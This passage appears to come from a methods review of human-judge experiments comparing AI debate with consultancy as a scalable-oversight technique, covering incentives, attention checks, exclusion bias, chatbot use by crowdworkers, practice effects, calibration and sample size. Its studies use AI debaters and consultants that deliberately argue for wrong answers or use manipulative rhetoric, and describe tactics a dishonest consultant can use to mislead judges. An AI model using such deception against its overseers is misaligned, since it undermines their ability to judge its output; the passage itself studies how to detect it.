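That bonus pays for very little effort. If careful reading raised a participant's chance of being right from 50% to 60%, the participant would earn an extra five cents on average, which is ten seconds' pay at $18 an hour. Even if careful reading guaranteed the right answer, the gain would be 25 cents, or 50 seconds' pay. The researchers had planned a $1 bonus and halved it to save money, but the larger bonus would still have paid for little effort.

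A small bonus might still help by showing judges that accuracy matters. We can't tell from this experiment, because it offered every participant the same bonus. To test this directly, researchers could randomly offer some judges a larger bonus and measure how much it changes accuracy under each protocol. If it improved accuracy more in consultancy than in debate, part of debate's advantage among poorly motivated judges would be due to the effort it saves them.

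Judges also need to understand what earns the reward. During training, Khan and colleagues showed their judges a quadratic score, which in its standard form penalises the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. Like the logarithmic rule, it rewards honest probabilities. But many judges believed they should always state maximum confidence, so the researchers removed the score.

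The mistake is understandable, because a judge who is right four times in five will see that a more confident answer would have scored better four times in five. Honest reporting scores better only on average, and the advantage can be small. A judge who is 80% confident can expect a quadratic penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and about 0.18 for reporting 95%, the highest confidence the judges could enter. Telling judges to report what they believe may work better than expecting them to work this out from their scores.

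### Timers and attention checks

Researchers can discourage skimming more directly. Liu and colleagues asked participants what their task was before showing them any debate. Anyone who failed twice could not continue and received no payment. The others practised on a short debate and learned whether they had chosen correctly.

In the main debate, participants had to open the speeches in order. Opening a speech started a countdown based on a reading speed of 600 words per minute, and participants could not move on until it ended. The countdowns totaled about 61 seconds for the shortest debate and 83 for the longest. After giving a verdict, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what had happened in the story.

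The researchers then excluded 31 of the 400 people who finished. They dropped two for failing the story question and 29 for reading at 400 words per minute or more, which is roughly the upper end of normal silent reading. At 400 words per minute, the longest debate would take about two minutes to read.

These checks catch only obvious carelessness. A timer measures how long a page stays open, but a participant can look at something else in the meantime. The answers to the story question were events such as the disappearance of a briefcase, which anyone who glanced at the opening speeches would know, so a correct answer does not show that someone followed the arguments.

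The participants who remained were right only about 52% of the time, which could mean that they paid little attention or that the cases were hard. They cannot all have been guessing, because their accuracy varied greatly between stories and the manipulative arguments shifted their verdicts by 8.6 points. If a fifth of them guessed, the shift among the rest would have been nearly 11 points. But instead of guessing, careless readers may be especially easy to sway with confident or technical language, in which case more careful judges would show a smaller shift.

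### How exclusions can bias a result

Removing careless judges can reduce noise, but it can also bias a comparison if the protocol affects who fails the check. Suppose researchers exclude everyone who cannot recall the decisive quotation in a session. In debates, 10% of judges fail this check, while in consultancies 30% do, because a dishonest consultant has no reason to mention the quotation. If judges who know the quotation are right 85% of the time and the others 50%, overall accuracy is 81.5% in debates and 74.5% in consultancies. After the exclusions, it is 85% in both, so the comparison no longer shows the advantage of debate.

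With everyone included, accuracy is 81.5% in debate and 74.5% in consultancy. After the exclusions, it is 85% in both. The check removes debate's entire seven-point advantage, which came from showing the quotation to more people.

A check completed before judges learn which condition they are in cannot cause this problem, because it changes who is in the study equally for every condition. Liu and colleagues' opening question worked this way, since they assigned participants to debates only after they had passed it. Their reading-speed rule was riskier because it applied after assignment. Padded arguments, one of the techniques they were testing, could make people skim and so be excluded from the analysis.

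There is little sign that this happened. If the 400 participants were split as planned, the speed rule and story question together removed 8 of the 80 people who read padded debates, 8 of the 80 who read debates without manipulation, and 4 to 6 of the 80 for each of the other techniques. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The same allocation implies that 23 of the excluded participants had read manipulated debates. If they chose sides at random, including them would lower the shift towards the manipulative side from 8.6 points to about 8. If all 23 chose the other side, which is very unlikely, the shift would fall to about 4.4 points, and chance could explain a shift that small. Publishing the result with everyone included would show how much the exclusions changed it.

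Researchers should also fix the rules before they see any verdicts. Otherwise they can try limits of 300, 400 and 500 words per minute and keep the one that gives the clearest result, perhaps without realising it. Liu and colleagues said in their preregistration, a public plan filed in advance, that they would exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check, but they did not specify either check. The plan also did not include the 400-word limit. They disclose this and have released the participants' responses, so others can test different limits.

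### Judges who ask a chatbot

Timers and recall questions were designed for people who do the task badly, but a newer problem is that some people give the task to an AI model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured this in a survey of 250 people about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, copying, and pasting, and flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted to using AI.

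The researchers flagged 8% of participants for suspected AI use in the standard survey on Prolific, the platform where Liu's team recruited, and 83.7% of participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These are estimates, because no independent record showed who had used AI, but the difference is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together.

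Excluding participants who finished too quickly would have missed most of the flagged participants. They took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although that difference could be due to chance. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of them answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Current AI models answered the same question correctly, so Xu and Malkin suspect that many participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

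This leaves it unclear how often people would use AI in a debate study, where the main response is a click. Those who did would distort the result differently from guessers. If a fraction *a* of judges pass on a model's verdict, the measured difference between protocols is

(1 − *a*) × (difference for people) + *a* × (difference for the model)

Suppose debate raises people's accuracy by ten points and doesn't change the model's. With 8% of judges using AI, the study would measure a gain of 9.2 points, but with 84% it would measure only 1.6. Overall accuracy might rise at the same time, making the judges look better than they are.

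Hiding the story from judges offers less protection when they consult a chatbot. Michael and colleagues used public-domain science fiction that was probably in GPT-4's training data, so a chatbot might supply the plot without being shown the debate. Judges of factual claims could ask the chatbot whether a claim was true.

Preventing AI use is difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, politely asking people not to use AI may have been enough. None of the 50 people who were asked were flagged, compared with four of the 50 who weren't, but a difference this small could be chance.

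Asking Prolific participants afterwards whether they had used AI was useless, because everyone denied it, including those whose copying and pasting suggested otherwise. Recording pasted text is more informative, and requiring a written explanation gives researchers something to record. Recording would still miss a judge who photographs the transcript, asks a chatbot for the answer and types a one-sentence explanation by hand. A generous accuracy bonus could make this more common, because it pays for a correct verdict however the judge obtained it.

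## Training judges and handling learning across sessions

Judges change with practice, even if they read every transcript carefully. Michael and colleagues collected judgments for about half a year, so some judges had months of practice by the end. If judges use one protocol mostly as beginners and another mostly once they are experienced, the measured difference between the protocols also includes the effect of practice.

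### What judges learn

Judges get better at the task itself as they learn to compare quotations, notice when a debater has avoided a question and decide when another round is worth the wait. Researchers studying how well professional raters could supervise an AI system want judges to have this skill, because professionals would judge hundreds of sessions. The skill becomes a problem when judges have more of it under one protocol than under the other.

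Judges also learn how debaters behave. Michael's participants came to vote firmly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie, although the instructions didn't tell them to. That habit is useful as long as future debaters behave the same way, but some of what judges learn won't carry over to other debaters. Participants found that GPT-4, when arguing for a wrong answer, might reveal the right one if asked to summarise the whole story. Judges who know this trick will do well against GPT-4, but their scores are poor evidence about a consultant without that weakness.

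Researchers almost never want judges to become familiar with the material. A judge who has already read about the characters in a story has evidence that neither debater supplied. Judges might also learn how the question writers think, which would help them in this experiment because the correct answer was the one the writer had marked correct. They showed little sign of this, since their opening probabilities were nearly always close to 50%.

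### Feedback during the experiment

Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer as soon as each session ended, so that the judges could quickly drop strategies that failed. The researchers wanted to get close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no participant could do better by changing strategy alone, and they could collect only a few hundred sessions. However, a real supervisor may never receive such feedback.

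Participants also met regularly to go over sessions that had gone wrong. They discussed a story only after everyone had finished with it, so the meetings didn't reveal the plot to anyone who still had a debate on it. By the time these meetings became regular, most participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still getting used to consultancy and GPT-4, so most of the discussion was about those two.

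In the meetings, judges learned specific tactics for consultancy. They could ask for long quotations from the beginning and end of the story, or ask the consultant to extend a quotation already given. They could also argue for the other answer and see how the consultant tried to disprove it. But the same people also worked as consultants, and they got advice for that role too. A dishonest consultant could say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or appear cooperative when the judge became suspicious. The meetings may therefore have raised or lowered accuracy in consultancy, depending on whether people learned more as judges or as consultants.

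### How practice could change the ten-point gap

Human debates had been running for about four months when consultancy began in June, and GPT-4 followed in July. The reported accuracies of 84% and 74% therefore average over judges with different amounts of practice.

General practice could have hidden part of debate's advantage. Suppose judges were right in 80% of debates in the spring and 88% in the summer, with half the debates in each period. Their average would be 84%, ten points ahead of consultancy, but debate's lead would be 14 points if only summer sessions were compared.

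Practice with a particular protocol could have had the opposite effect. Suppose judges' accuracy had levelled off at 84% in debates before June, while their accuracy in consultancy rose from 68% in the first half of the consultancy sessions to 80% in the second half. The average for consultancy would again be 74%, but experienced judges would be only four points more accurate with debate.

Both scenarios fit the published averages. A useful check would be to compare only the sessions from June onwards, leaving out each judge's first few consultancies, but using fewer sessions would make the estimate noisier.

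### What controlling for judge identity repairs

The mixed-effects model described earlier corrects for changes in who was judging but not for practice, because it treats each judge's skill as fixed. A judge who was right 80% of the time in March and 88% in July has the same estimated skill in both months. The model still compares that judge's debates from early and late sessions with their consultancies from late sessions alone. The extra term for each judge's strength in a particular protocol is also fixed over time.

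The model also has no term for the debaters. They were learning too, and the mix of people arguing differed between protocols. If dishonest consultants improved over the summer, their improvement would appear in the model's estimates as a weakness of consultancy.

### Training first, then withholding the answers

Khan and colleagues tried to have judges do most of their learning before the comparison began. During a week of training, recruits judged 24 sessions, divided equally among the protocols, and saw the right answer after each one. The training used easy questions about magazine articles, while the later experiments used hard questions about science fiction. The researchers chose this split because a useful supervision method should let people learn on questions with known answers and then judge questions whose answers are unknown.

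After screening, judges spent five weeks on seven batches of questions while the researchers adjusted the prompts and debaters. The final test took four weeks. To reduce learning effects, the researchers did not show judges any correct answers after the initial training.

The iteration phase produced 2,362 judgments, or about 112 for each of the 21 judges. Including training and screening, a typical judge had completed about 160 sessions before starting the final 45. Judges probably improved little after that, but they could still notice a model's habits or tire of the work, even with the answers withheld.

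In the final test, the researchers used a Latin square, which rotates questions among protocols from one judge to the next, and shuffled the order of questions for each judge. Practice should therefore have affected debate and consultancy about equally, so comparing the two within this test is more trustworthy than comparing experiments run in different months.

### Stories that each judge can use only once

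Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. Two or three participants read each story to debate it, so one story could have produced at most 17 judgments even if all 19 participants had been available.

Khan and colleagues had a stricter rule that no story could appear in more than one human experiment, or more than once within an experiment. This rule and their other filters left 200 usable questions. The seven iteration batches and the final test contained 191 in total. Model judges don't remember earlier sessions, so the researchers could give them the same questions repeatedly and use up to five questions per story.

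A new group of judges could reuse the old stories, but they would need training. Researchers who plan many rounds of testing should therefore set aside questions for the final test at the start. They also need to decide how many good questions to use for practice.

### One debate per person

Carro and colleagues avoided the problem with a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one condition. Each participant judged a single session, so one debate could not affect a judge's verdict in another.

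They also tested whether the effects of a debate spread to related claims. Some judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another on the same general topic. For example, after a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original claim before the debate and 58.4% on the related claim afterwards. Chance could easily explain the rise (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests), and the second question may have been easier. The experiment therefore neither shows nor rules out that knowledge carries over.

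Liu and colleagues also gave each participant one debate. Everyone first did the same practice round, so practice could not favour one condition. Because each person judged only once, four detective stories were enough for 369 people. If participants had judged repeatedly without seeing a story twice, each would have run out of stories after four sessions.

The drawback of these designs is that every judge is nearly a beginner. One practice round can teach people how the task works, but probably not how to question a dishonest consultant.

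### When every judge starts with the same protocol

Rahman and colleagues had every judge do consultancy first. The 68 participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancies each. The researchers then picked 51 participants for the debate phase, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges completed an average of 8.8 debates each. The researchers assigned each participant at most 15 claims.

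The order of the sessions and the selection of judges could both make debate look better. By the time they saw a debate, judges had practised on several consultancies, and the less engaged people had gone. Boredom could have had the opposite effect, since each session took about 11 minutes.

Selection alone probably can't explain the ten-point advantage. The researchers dropped a quarter of the judges. In the earlier screening example, dropping the lowest-scoring quarter raised average accuracy by only one to three points. Judges' accuracy before they saw any arguments was also similar in the two phases, at 61.4% for consultancy and 63.2% for debate.

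The effect of practice is harder to estimate. All the claims concerned COVID-19, and the researchers matched them to survey questions each judge had answered on subjects such as masks and vaccines. A judge could therefore have learned something about masks in a consultancy and used it in a later debate. The researchers' regressions account for differences between participants but not for session number. Adding session number would help little, because none of the judges started with debate.

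### The same judges or different judges

In a within-subjects design, each judge uses both protocols, so a generally strong judge raises both averages and the difference between them is less noisy. Suppose 20 judges each complete 20 debates and 20 consultancies, with an average accuracy of 80%. The standard error of the difference is then √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2.8 percentage points.

Now suppose ten judges do only debates and the other ten do only consultancies. One group may happen to contain better judges. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, roughly the spread in Michael's human debates, the standard error becomes

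√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 400 + 2 × 0.055² / 10) = 3.7 points.

Getting back to 2.8 points would take about 35 judges instead of 20. Giving the original 20 more sessions would help less, because the two groups would still be uneven.

With one session per person, 800 people would also give a standard error of 2.8 points. That design needs the same number of judgments but 40 times as many people, and it measures beginners. To study how professional raters would perform, I would choose repeated judging, provided that the schedule separates the effect of practice from the effect of the protocol.

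### A schedule that balances practice

Counterbalancing means arranging the order of conditions so that each one comes early and late equally often. This schedule does so for four judges, four sessions and four stories:

| Judge | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debate, story 1 | Consultancy, story 2 | Consultancy, story 3 | Debate, story 4 |
| 2 | Consultancy, story 3 | Debate, story 4 | Debate, story 1 | Consultancy, story 2 |
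| 3 | Debate, story 2 | Consultancy, story 1 | Consultancy, story 4 | Debate, story 3 |
| 4 | Consultancy, story 4 | Debate, story 3 | Debate, story 2 | Consultancy, story 1 |

Each judge does two debates and two consultancies without repeating a story. Every session also includes two debates and two consultancies, and every story appears twice under each protocol.

Suppose judges start at 80% in debate and 70% in consultancy, and gain three points per session whichever protocol they use. Judge 1 averages 84.5% in debates and 74.5% in consultancies, so the difference is the true ten points. If every judge did both consultancies first, the averages would be 87.5% and 71.5%, and debate's advantage would appear to be 16 points. If they did both debates first, it would appear to be four points.

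Learning may also slow down. If judges gained six points after the first session and nothing afterwards, judge 1 would show a seven-point advantage for debate and judge 2 would show 13, but the two would still average ten. This is why half the judges need to start with each protocol.

The schedule doesn't specify which answer the consultant defends. Researchers should randomise this separately for each session so that judges can't use past sessions to guess it. Khan and colleagues deliberately avoided giving each judge an equal number of correct and incorrect consultants. If a judge knew that exactly six of 12 consultants would be correct and had believed five of the first six, the judge could guess that only one of the remaining six was correct.

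Counterbalancing doesn't help when one protocol teaches more than the other. Suppose judging a debate teaches people what to ask a consultant, raising their accuracy in later consultancies by four points, while consultancies teach them nothing about debates. Six of the eight consultancies in the schedule come after a debate, so average consultancy accuracy rises by three points and debate's measured advantage shrinks from ten points to seven. Researchers can check for this by analysing the first sessions separately, but they would have only a quarter of the data.

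### Adding session number to the analysis

Researchers can also estimate the effect of practice directly. One suitable model is

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β₁*C* + β₂ ln *t* + β₃*C* ln *t* + *uⱼ*)

Here *C* is 1 for consultancy and 0 for debate, *t* is the judge's session number, and *uⱼ* is the judge's general skill. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 session to 2 has the same effect as going from 10 to 20, which is a reasonable guess if most learning happens early. β₂ measures learning in debate, and β₃ measures how much faster or slower judges learn in consultancy than in debate.

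Suppose the estimates are β₀ = 1.2, β₁ = −0.8, β₂ = 0.2 and β₃ = 0.1. In the first session, an average judge is right 77% of the time in debate and 60% in consultancy. By the twentieth, the judge is right 86% of the time in debate and 79% in consultancy. Debate's advantage falls from 17 percentage points to 7, so a single average would describe neither beginners nor experienced judges. The researchers should report the difference at several levels of experience.

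For an experiment like Michael's, the model should also include the number of previous sessions with the same protocol, because a judge's twentieth session could have been their first consultancy. If judges joined at different times, the data could help separate the effects of general practice from those of practice with consultancy.

### Evidence on how fast judges improve

The main results of these five studies give accuracy by protocol, not by session, so they don't show how judges' accuracy changed with practice. The closest substitute is the series of experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which debate accuracy ranged only from 86% to 92%. Because the debaters and questions also changed, this narrow range shows only that accuracy didn't improve dramatically after training. The same judges did worse in a later experiment with weaker debaters, despite their extra experience, so a lack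 of practice can't explain that drop.

Others might be able to look for a learning curve in the debate dataset that Michael and colleagues released, but they could detect only a steep one. If we split the 154 human debates into an earlier and a later half, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 5.9 points, so judges would have to improve by about 12 points between the halves for the change to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

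## Asking judges for confidence and checking it

Two judges can be right equally often but differ in how well they know which of their verdicts are doubtful. Researchers can send a doubtful verdict to a second judge or leave it out of the training data, but a confident mistake looks the same as a good verdict. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will at least stay unsure when a debate is too complex for them to follow. That requires good calibration, meaning that judges are right in about 80% of the verdicts they give with 80% confidence, and similarly at other levels.

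### Scoring ten judgments

The Brier score is the quadratic penalty described earlier, averaged over all judgments:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. Researchers sort the judgments into bins by confidence, usually 10 points wide, and find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the judgments.

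Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, and seven are right:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points | 0.910 |
| 85% | 2 | 2 | 100% | 15 points | 0.045 |
| 75% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 25 points | 0.625 |
| 65% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 35 points | 0.1225 |
| 55% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 55 points | 0.3025 |

The squared distances add up to 2.005, so the Brier score is 0.20. Almost half of that total comes from the one wrong verdict at 95%. The calibration error is

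(4 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.55) / 10 = 0.25.

If a judge got the same seven answers right but said 70% every time, the calibration error would be zero, but the ratings would be useless for identifying the three mistakes. The Brier score would be 0.21, slightly worse than in the example. Unlike calibration error, the Brier score rewards judges for being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. But it also improves when judges are right more often, so a better score does not necessarily mean better calibration.

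Calibration error also doesn't show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident. In the example, average confidence is 82% and accuracy is 70%, so the judge is overconfident by 12 points overall, despite being underconfident in two of the bins. The calibration error is always at least as large as this overall gap.

### Why small bins exaggerate the error

A perfectly calibrated judge will usually have a calibration error above zero, because luck moves the accuracy in each bin up or down and the calculation counts both as errors. Take a bin containing one verdict at 90% confidence. If the verdict is right the gap is 0.1, and if it is wrong the gap is 0.9, so the expected gap for a perfectly calibrated judge is

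0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

With ten verdicts in the bin, the expected gap is still 0.07. It falls to about 0.02 with a hundred.

Wider bins reduce this inflation but can hide real errors, because overconfidence at one level cancels underconfidence at another. Sorting the ten example verdicts into only two bins, above and below 80%, lowers the calibration error from 0.25 to 0.12. Calibration errors from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar bins and similar numbers of judgments.

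Michael and colleagues used 10-point bins and found a calibration error of 0.11 for final verdicts in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. With GPT-4 arguing, the figures were 0.16 for debate and 0.17 for consultancy. Even if judges were perfectly calibrated, we should expect an error of about 0.06 for the 154 human debates and 0.07 for the 96 human consultancies, assuming judgments were spread evenly over five bins from 50% to 100%. The difference in sample size therefore explains little of the gap between 0.11 and 0.17, but chance could explain much of it. When judges are overconfident in every bin, calibration error equals average confidence minus accuracy, so it is about as uncertain as accuracy. The standard error of the difference in accuracy between these two conditions was 0.054, nearly as large as the 0.06 difference in calibration error.

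### Several reports from one debate

Michael and colleagues drew their calibration curves from the probabilities that judges gave at every turn, to put more data in each bin. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, so 154 debates provide more than 400 probabilities.

The 416 reports still describe only 154 debates. Suppose a judge favours the same wrong answer throughout, with 70% confidence after the first round, 85% after the second and 95% after the third. That one mistake adds an error to three bins. Each bin may contain more debates than it would with final verdicts alone, but errors in different bins are correlated. If all the reports from a debate were right or wrong together, treating the 416 reports as independent would make the standard errors about 40% too small. Researchers can avoid this by resampling whole debates, with all their reports, when they calculate a confidence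 interval.

Pooling also changes what the calibration curve describes, because long debates count more than short ones and most of the reports come from judges who have not finished. GPT-4 debates had the lowest calibration error in the pooled data, apparently because their judges often reported confidence between 50% and 60%, a range where reports were better calibrated. A researcher who wants to know whether to trust a verdict should use the final reports.

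### Conflicting results

| Study | Confidence scale | Accuracy in debate | Confidence in debate | Confidence in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 5% to 95% for each answer | 88% | Underconfident | Worse Brier scores than in debate |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Probability for each answer | 84% | Underconfident below 90%, overconfident above | Overconfident |
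| Rahman and colleagues | Rating from 0 to 100 | 70% | Overconfident; Brier score 0.231 | Overconfident; Brier score 0.335 |
| Carro and colleagues | Rating from 0 to 100 | 58% | Average rating 68 | Average rating 73, with 49% accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 7 | 52% | Top two ratings right less than half the time | Not tested |

All the studies that tested both debate and consultancy favour debate. Rahman and colleagues found a large difference in Brier scores, but part of it only reflects accuracy. If judges had always stated their group's average accuracy as their confidence, 70% after debate and 60% after consultancy, their calibration error would have been zero and their Brier scores 0.21 and 0.24. Accuracy alone therefore explains about 0.03 of the 0.104 difference.

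The actual scores were worse than those by 0.02 in debate and 0.095 in consultancy. After consultancy, judges would have scored better by answering 50% every time. The typical gap between their confidence and their accuracy (the square root of the average squared gap) must have been at least about 15 points in debate and 31 in consultancy.

Changes in judges' confidence also favoured debate over consultancy. Rahman and colleagues weighted each judge's confidence by whether the answer was right, and measured how far this weighted confidence moved. Debate moved it about 15 points towards the truth among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy moved sceptics 7 points towards the truth, a change that chance could explain, and moved mainstream judges 13 points away from it.

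In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy with a single persuasive expert apparently made judges more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57% to 73% while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, so the gap between the two grew from 6 points to 25. Debate also raised confidence, from 58% to 68%, but accuracy rose more, and the gap narrowed from 17 points to 10.

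Computing these gaps means treating a rating as a probability, which may not be what the judges meant. A person choosing between two answers should be at least 50% sure of the preferred one, but on a scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident", a rating of 30 is a natural way to express a weak preference.

### Why judges were underconfident in one study and overconfident in another

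Khan and colleagues found that their judges were underconfident, and the simplest explanation is that the judges could not enter a confidence above 95%. A judge who was certain and right would look underconfident by five percentage points.

But a limit at the top of the scale cannot explain all of the underconfidence, because the published results also show underconfidence lower on the scale. Judges were right in 88% of static debates, which they read as finished transcripts. They gave 65% of their verdicts at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. The remaining verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, although judges had given each of them less than 75% confidence.

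The limit also would not have removed the overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found. Their judges were right in 88% of the human debates where they were at least 95% confident. If the software had capped these reports at 95%, the judges would still have been overconfident by seven percentage points. That estimate is uncertain, because its standard error would be 2.6 points even if all 154 judgments had been in this group.

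The contrast is also the opposite of what feedback would be expected to produce. Michael's judges were overconfident at the top of the scale, even though they had feedback after every session and a scoring rule that penalized confident mistakes. Khan's judges had no feedback after training and were underconfident. Perhaps people become cautious when nobody tells them how they are doing, or perhaps Michael's judges would have been even more overconfident without feedback. The two experiments also differed in their debaters, questions and judges, so comparing them cannot show how feedback affected confidence.

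It is also unclear whether training improves calibration. The trained judges in these two experiments were better calibrated than the crowdworkers in the other three, but their accuracy suggests that they also had easier cases. The randomised test of training proposed earlier could separate these explanations if researchers also randomised feedback and the confidence scale.

Difficulty fits the overall pattern better, since overconfidence was generally worse where accuracy was lower. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. People's confidence tends to vary less than their accuracy, so they are too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones. The two-answer format adds to the effect, because judges who are right only half the time cannot be underconfident if the lowest confidence they can state in their chosen answer is 50%.

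Carro and colleagues provide evidence for this from one experiment, in which all judges had the same scale, training and debaters. After debate, judges who had started with a true general belief about the topic averaged 66% confidence and were right 70% of the time. Those who had started with a false belief averaged 70% confidence and were right 44% of the time. The 26-point difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The task was harder for judges with a false belief, but their confidence was no lower. However, the researchers could not assign beliefs at random, and people who hold false beliefs may differ in other ways.

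This also means recruitment can change a study's calibration result. If Carro and colleagues had recruited only people with true beliefs, instead of balancing the two groups, they would have found slight underconfidence in debate.

### Manipulation and confident mistakes

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 107 of the 369 judges gave one of the top two confidence ratings, and those 107 were right less than half the time. One possible explanation is the manipulative arguments, since rhetoric can make a weak case feel certain.

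The manipulation techniques did not noticeably increase the share of very confident judges. In debates with manipulation, 86 of 297 judges (29%) gave one of the top two confidence ratings, compared with 21 of 72 (also 29%) in debates without it. Because the techniques favoured the right side as often as the wrong one, they should have pushed as many judges towards confident correct answers as towards confident mistakes. This could weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, but it would not push the accuracy of confident judges below 50%.

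More confident judges were somewhat more likely to side with the manipulative debater. The odds rose by 19% for each extra point of confidence, with a 95% interval from no increase to 42%. By this estimate, a judge with a 55% chance of choosing the manipulative debater at a confidence rating of 4 would have a 63% chance at a rating of 6. The evidence is weak (p = 0.048), and another explanation could be that persuasive arguments both raise confidence and win votes.

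Misleading cases may be the better explanation. In the missing-briefcase story, where only 29% of judges were right, the evidence must have led most of them to the wrong person. If people feel more confident when the evidence seems clearer, the most confident judges of that story would often be wrong. Accuracy on the other stories was 51%, 66% and 72%, and combining all four could hide a useful relationship between confidence and accuracy in the easier stories. Analysing each story separately would show whether it does.

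### Discarding unsure verdicts

Researchers can use judges' confidence even when it is badly calibrated, provided that confident verdicts are right more often than less confident ones. For example, they can set a threshold and discard every verdict whose confidence falls below it.

For static debates, Khan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88% to 94% by discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence. Out of 100 verdicts, this would keep 65, about 4 of them wrong, and discard 35, about 8 of them wrong. The threshold therefore removes two-thirds of the wrong verdicts, but also about 27 correct ones. Each of the four protocols had about 240 judgments, so the 94% comes from roughly 155 verdicts and has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

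Carro and colleagues applied confidence thresholds to verdicts given after debates, pooling verdicts from their single-judge experiment with those from judges who would later discuss the debate in groups. Accuracy was 61.3% without a threshold, 74.0% at a threshold of 75, and 75.0% at a threshold of 85, which left only 27.6% of the verdicts. Of every 100 verdicts, the stricter threshold would keep about 7 wrong ones and discard about 41 correct ones. This may be worthwhile if the discarded questions can go to an expert, but a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still reward the wrong debater.

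In Michael's human debates, by contrast, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were only four points more accurate than the average verdict. In the detective stories, keeping only the most confident judges would not have helped. With a sample of 107 such judges, they could still have been up to about nine points more accurate than the others, but that is well below the 17- and 19-point differences between kept and discarded verdicts in the experiments by Khan and Carro.

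A confidence threshold that works in one study may therefore fail in another. Researchers should set it in advance, as with exclusion rules, using practice questions that have known answers and are as hard and as misleading as the real ones. Otherwise, a threshold expected to give 94% accuracy may give much less.

Comparing protocols at the same confidence threshold can be misleading. If judges feel surer in one protocol, the threshold keeps more of its verdicts, including more of its doubtful ones. It is fairer to keep the same share of verdicts from each, such as the most confident half. Khan and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of verdicts kept, and debate was more accurate than consultancy at every share. Groups of judges can also use confidence to weight their votes, which keeps every verdict but still depends on confident judges being right more often.

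### Confidence in model judges

Khan and colleagues also tested whether an AI model's confidence was reliable. They gave GPT-4-Turbo the transcripts that people had judged and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answer labels. The model was overconfident under every protocol, whereas people judging the same debates were underconfident. It sometimes remained more than 98% confident even when swapping the two answers' labels reversed its verdict. Discarding its less confident verdicts improved accuracy more in debate than in consultancy, where accuracy stayed fairly low even among its most confident verdicts.

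That result comes from a 2023 model. Carro and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Sonnet 4, which they chose because it was weaker than the debaters, and asked it to rate its own confidence. After debates, its average confidence was 85% and its accuracy was 79%. This 6-point gap is smaller than the 10-point gap for people in the same study, but the model also knew more of the answers beforehand. Before the debates, its confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 85%, so the debates lowered its accuracy but barely changed its confidence.

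When the researchers instructed the model to hold a true general belief, it was right 93% of the time after debate, and its confidence was 82%. With a false belief, it was right 8% of the time, and its confidence was 80%. That 2-point difference is too small for any confidence threshold to reliably separate the two groups. But the false belief came from an instruction to adopt a perspective, so the model may have been rating its confidence in that role.

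## Deciding how many judges, questions and judgments are needed

Before recruiting, researchers should decide how many judgments they need to have left after applying exclusion rules and confidence thresholds. The number depends on the smallest difference they want to detect and on how many judgments share a judge or a question. Several published comparisons of debate and consultancy had less than a 50% chance of detecting a ten-point difference.

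### From a difference to a sample size

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

Suppose judges are right with probability *p*₁ in debate and *p*₂ in consultancy, and a study collects *n* independent judgments of each. The standard error of the measured difference is

√( (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n* )

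By convention, a difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured difference clears that line in 80% of studies only if the true difference is another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting the true difference equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between accuracies of 84% and 74% takes 7.85 × 0.3268 / 0.01, or about 257 judgments per condition. Reaching 90% power would take about a third more.

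| True difference | Judgments per condition if debate accuracy is 84% | If debate accuracy is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 72 | 95 |
| 15 points | 122 | 171 |
| 10 points | 257 | 385 |
| 5 points | 943 | 1,531 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments. Hard tasks, where accuracy is close to 50%, also need more of them.

### The power of published comparisons

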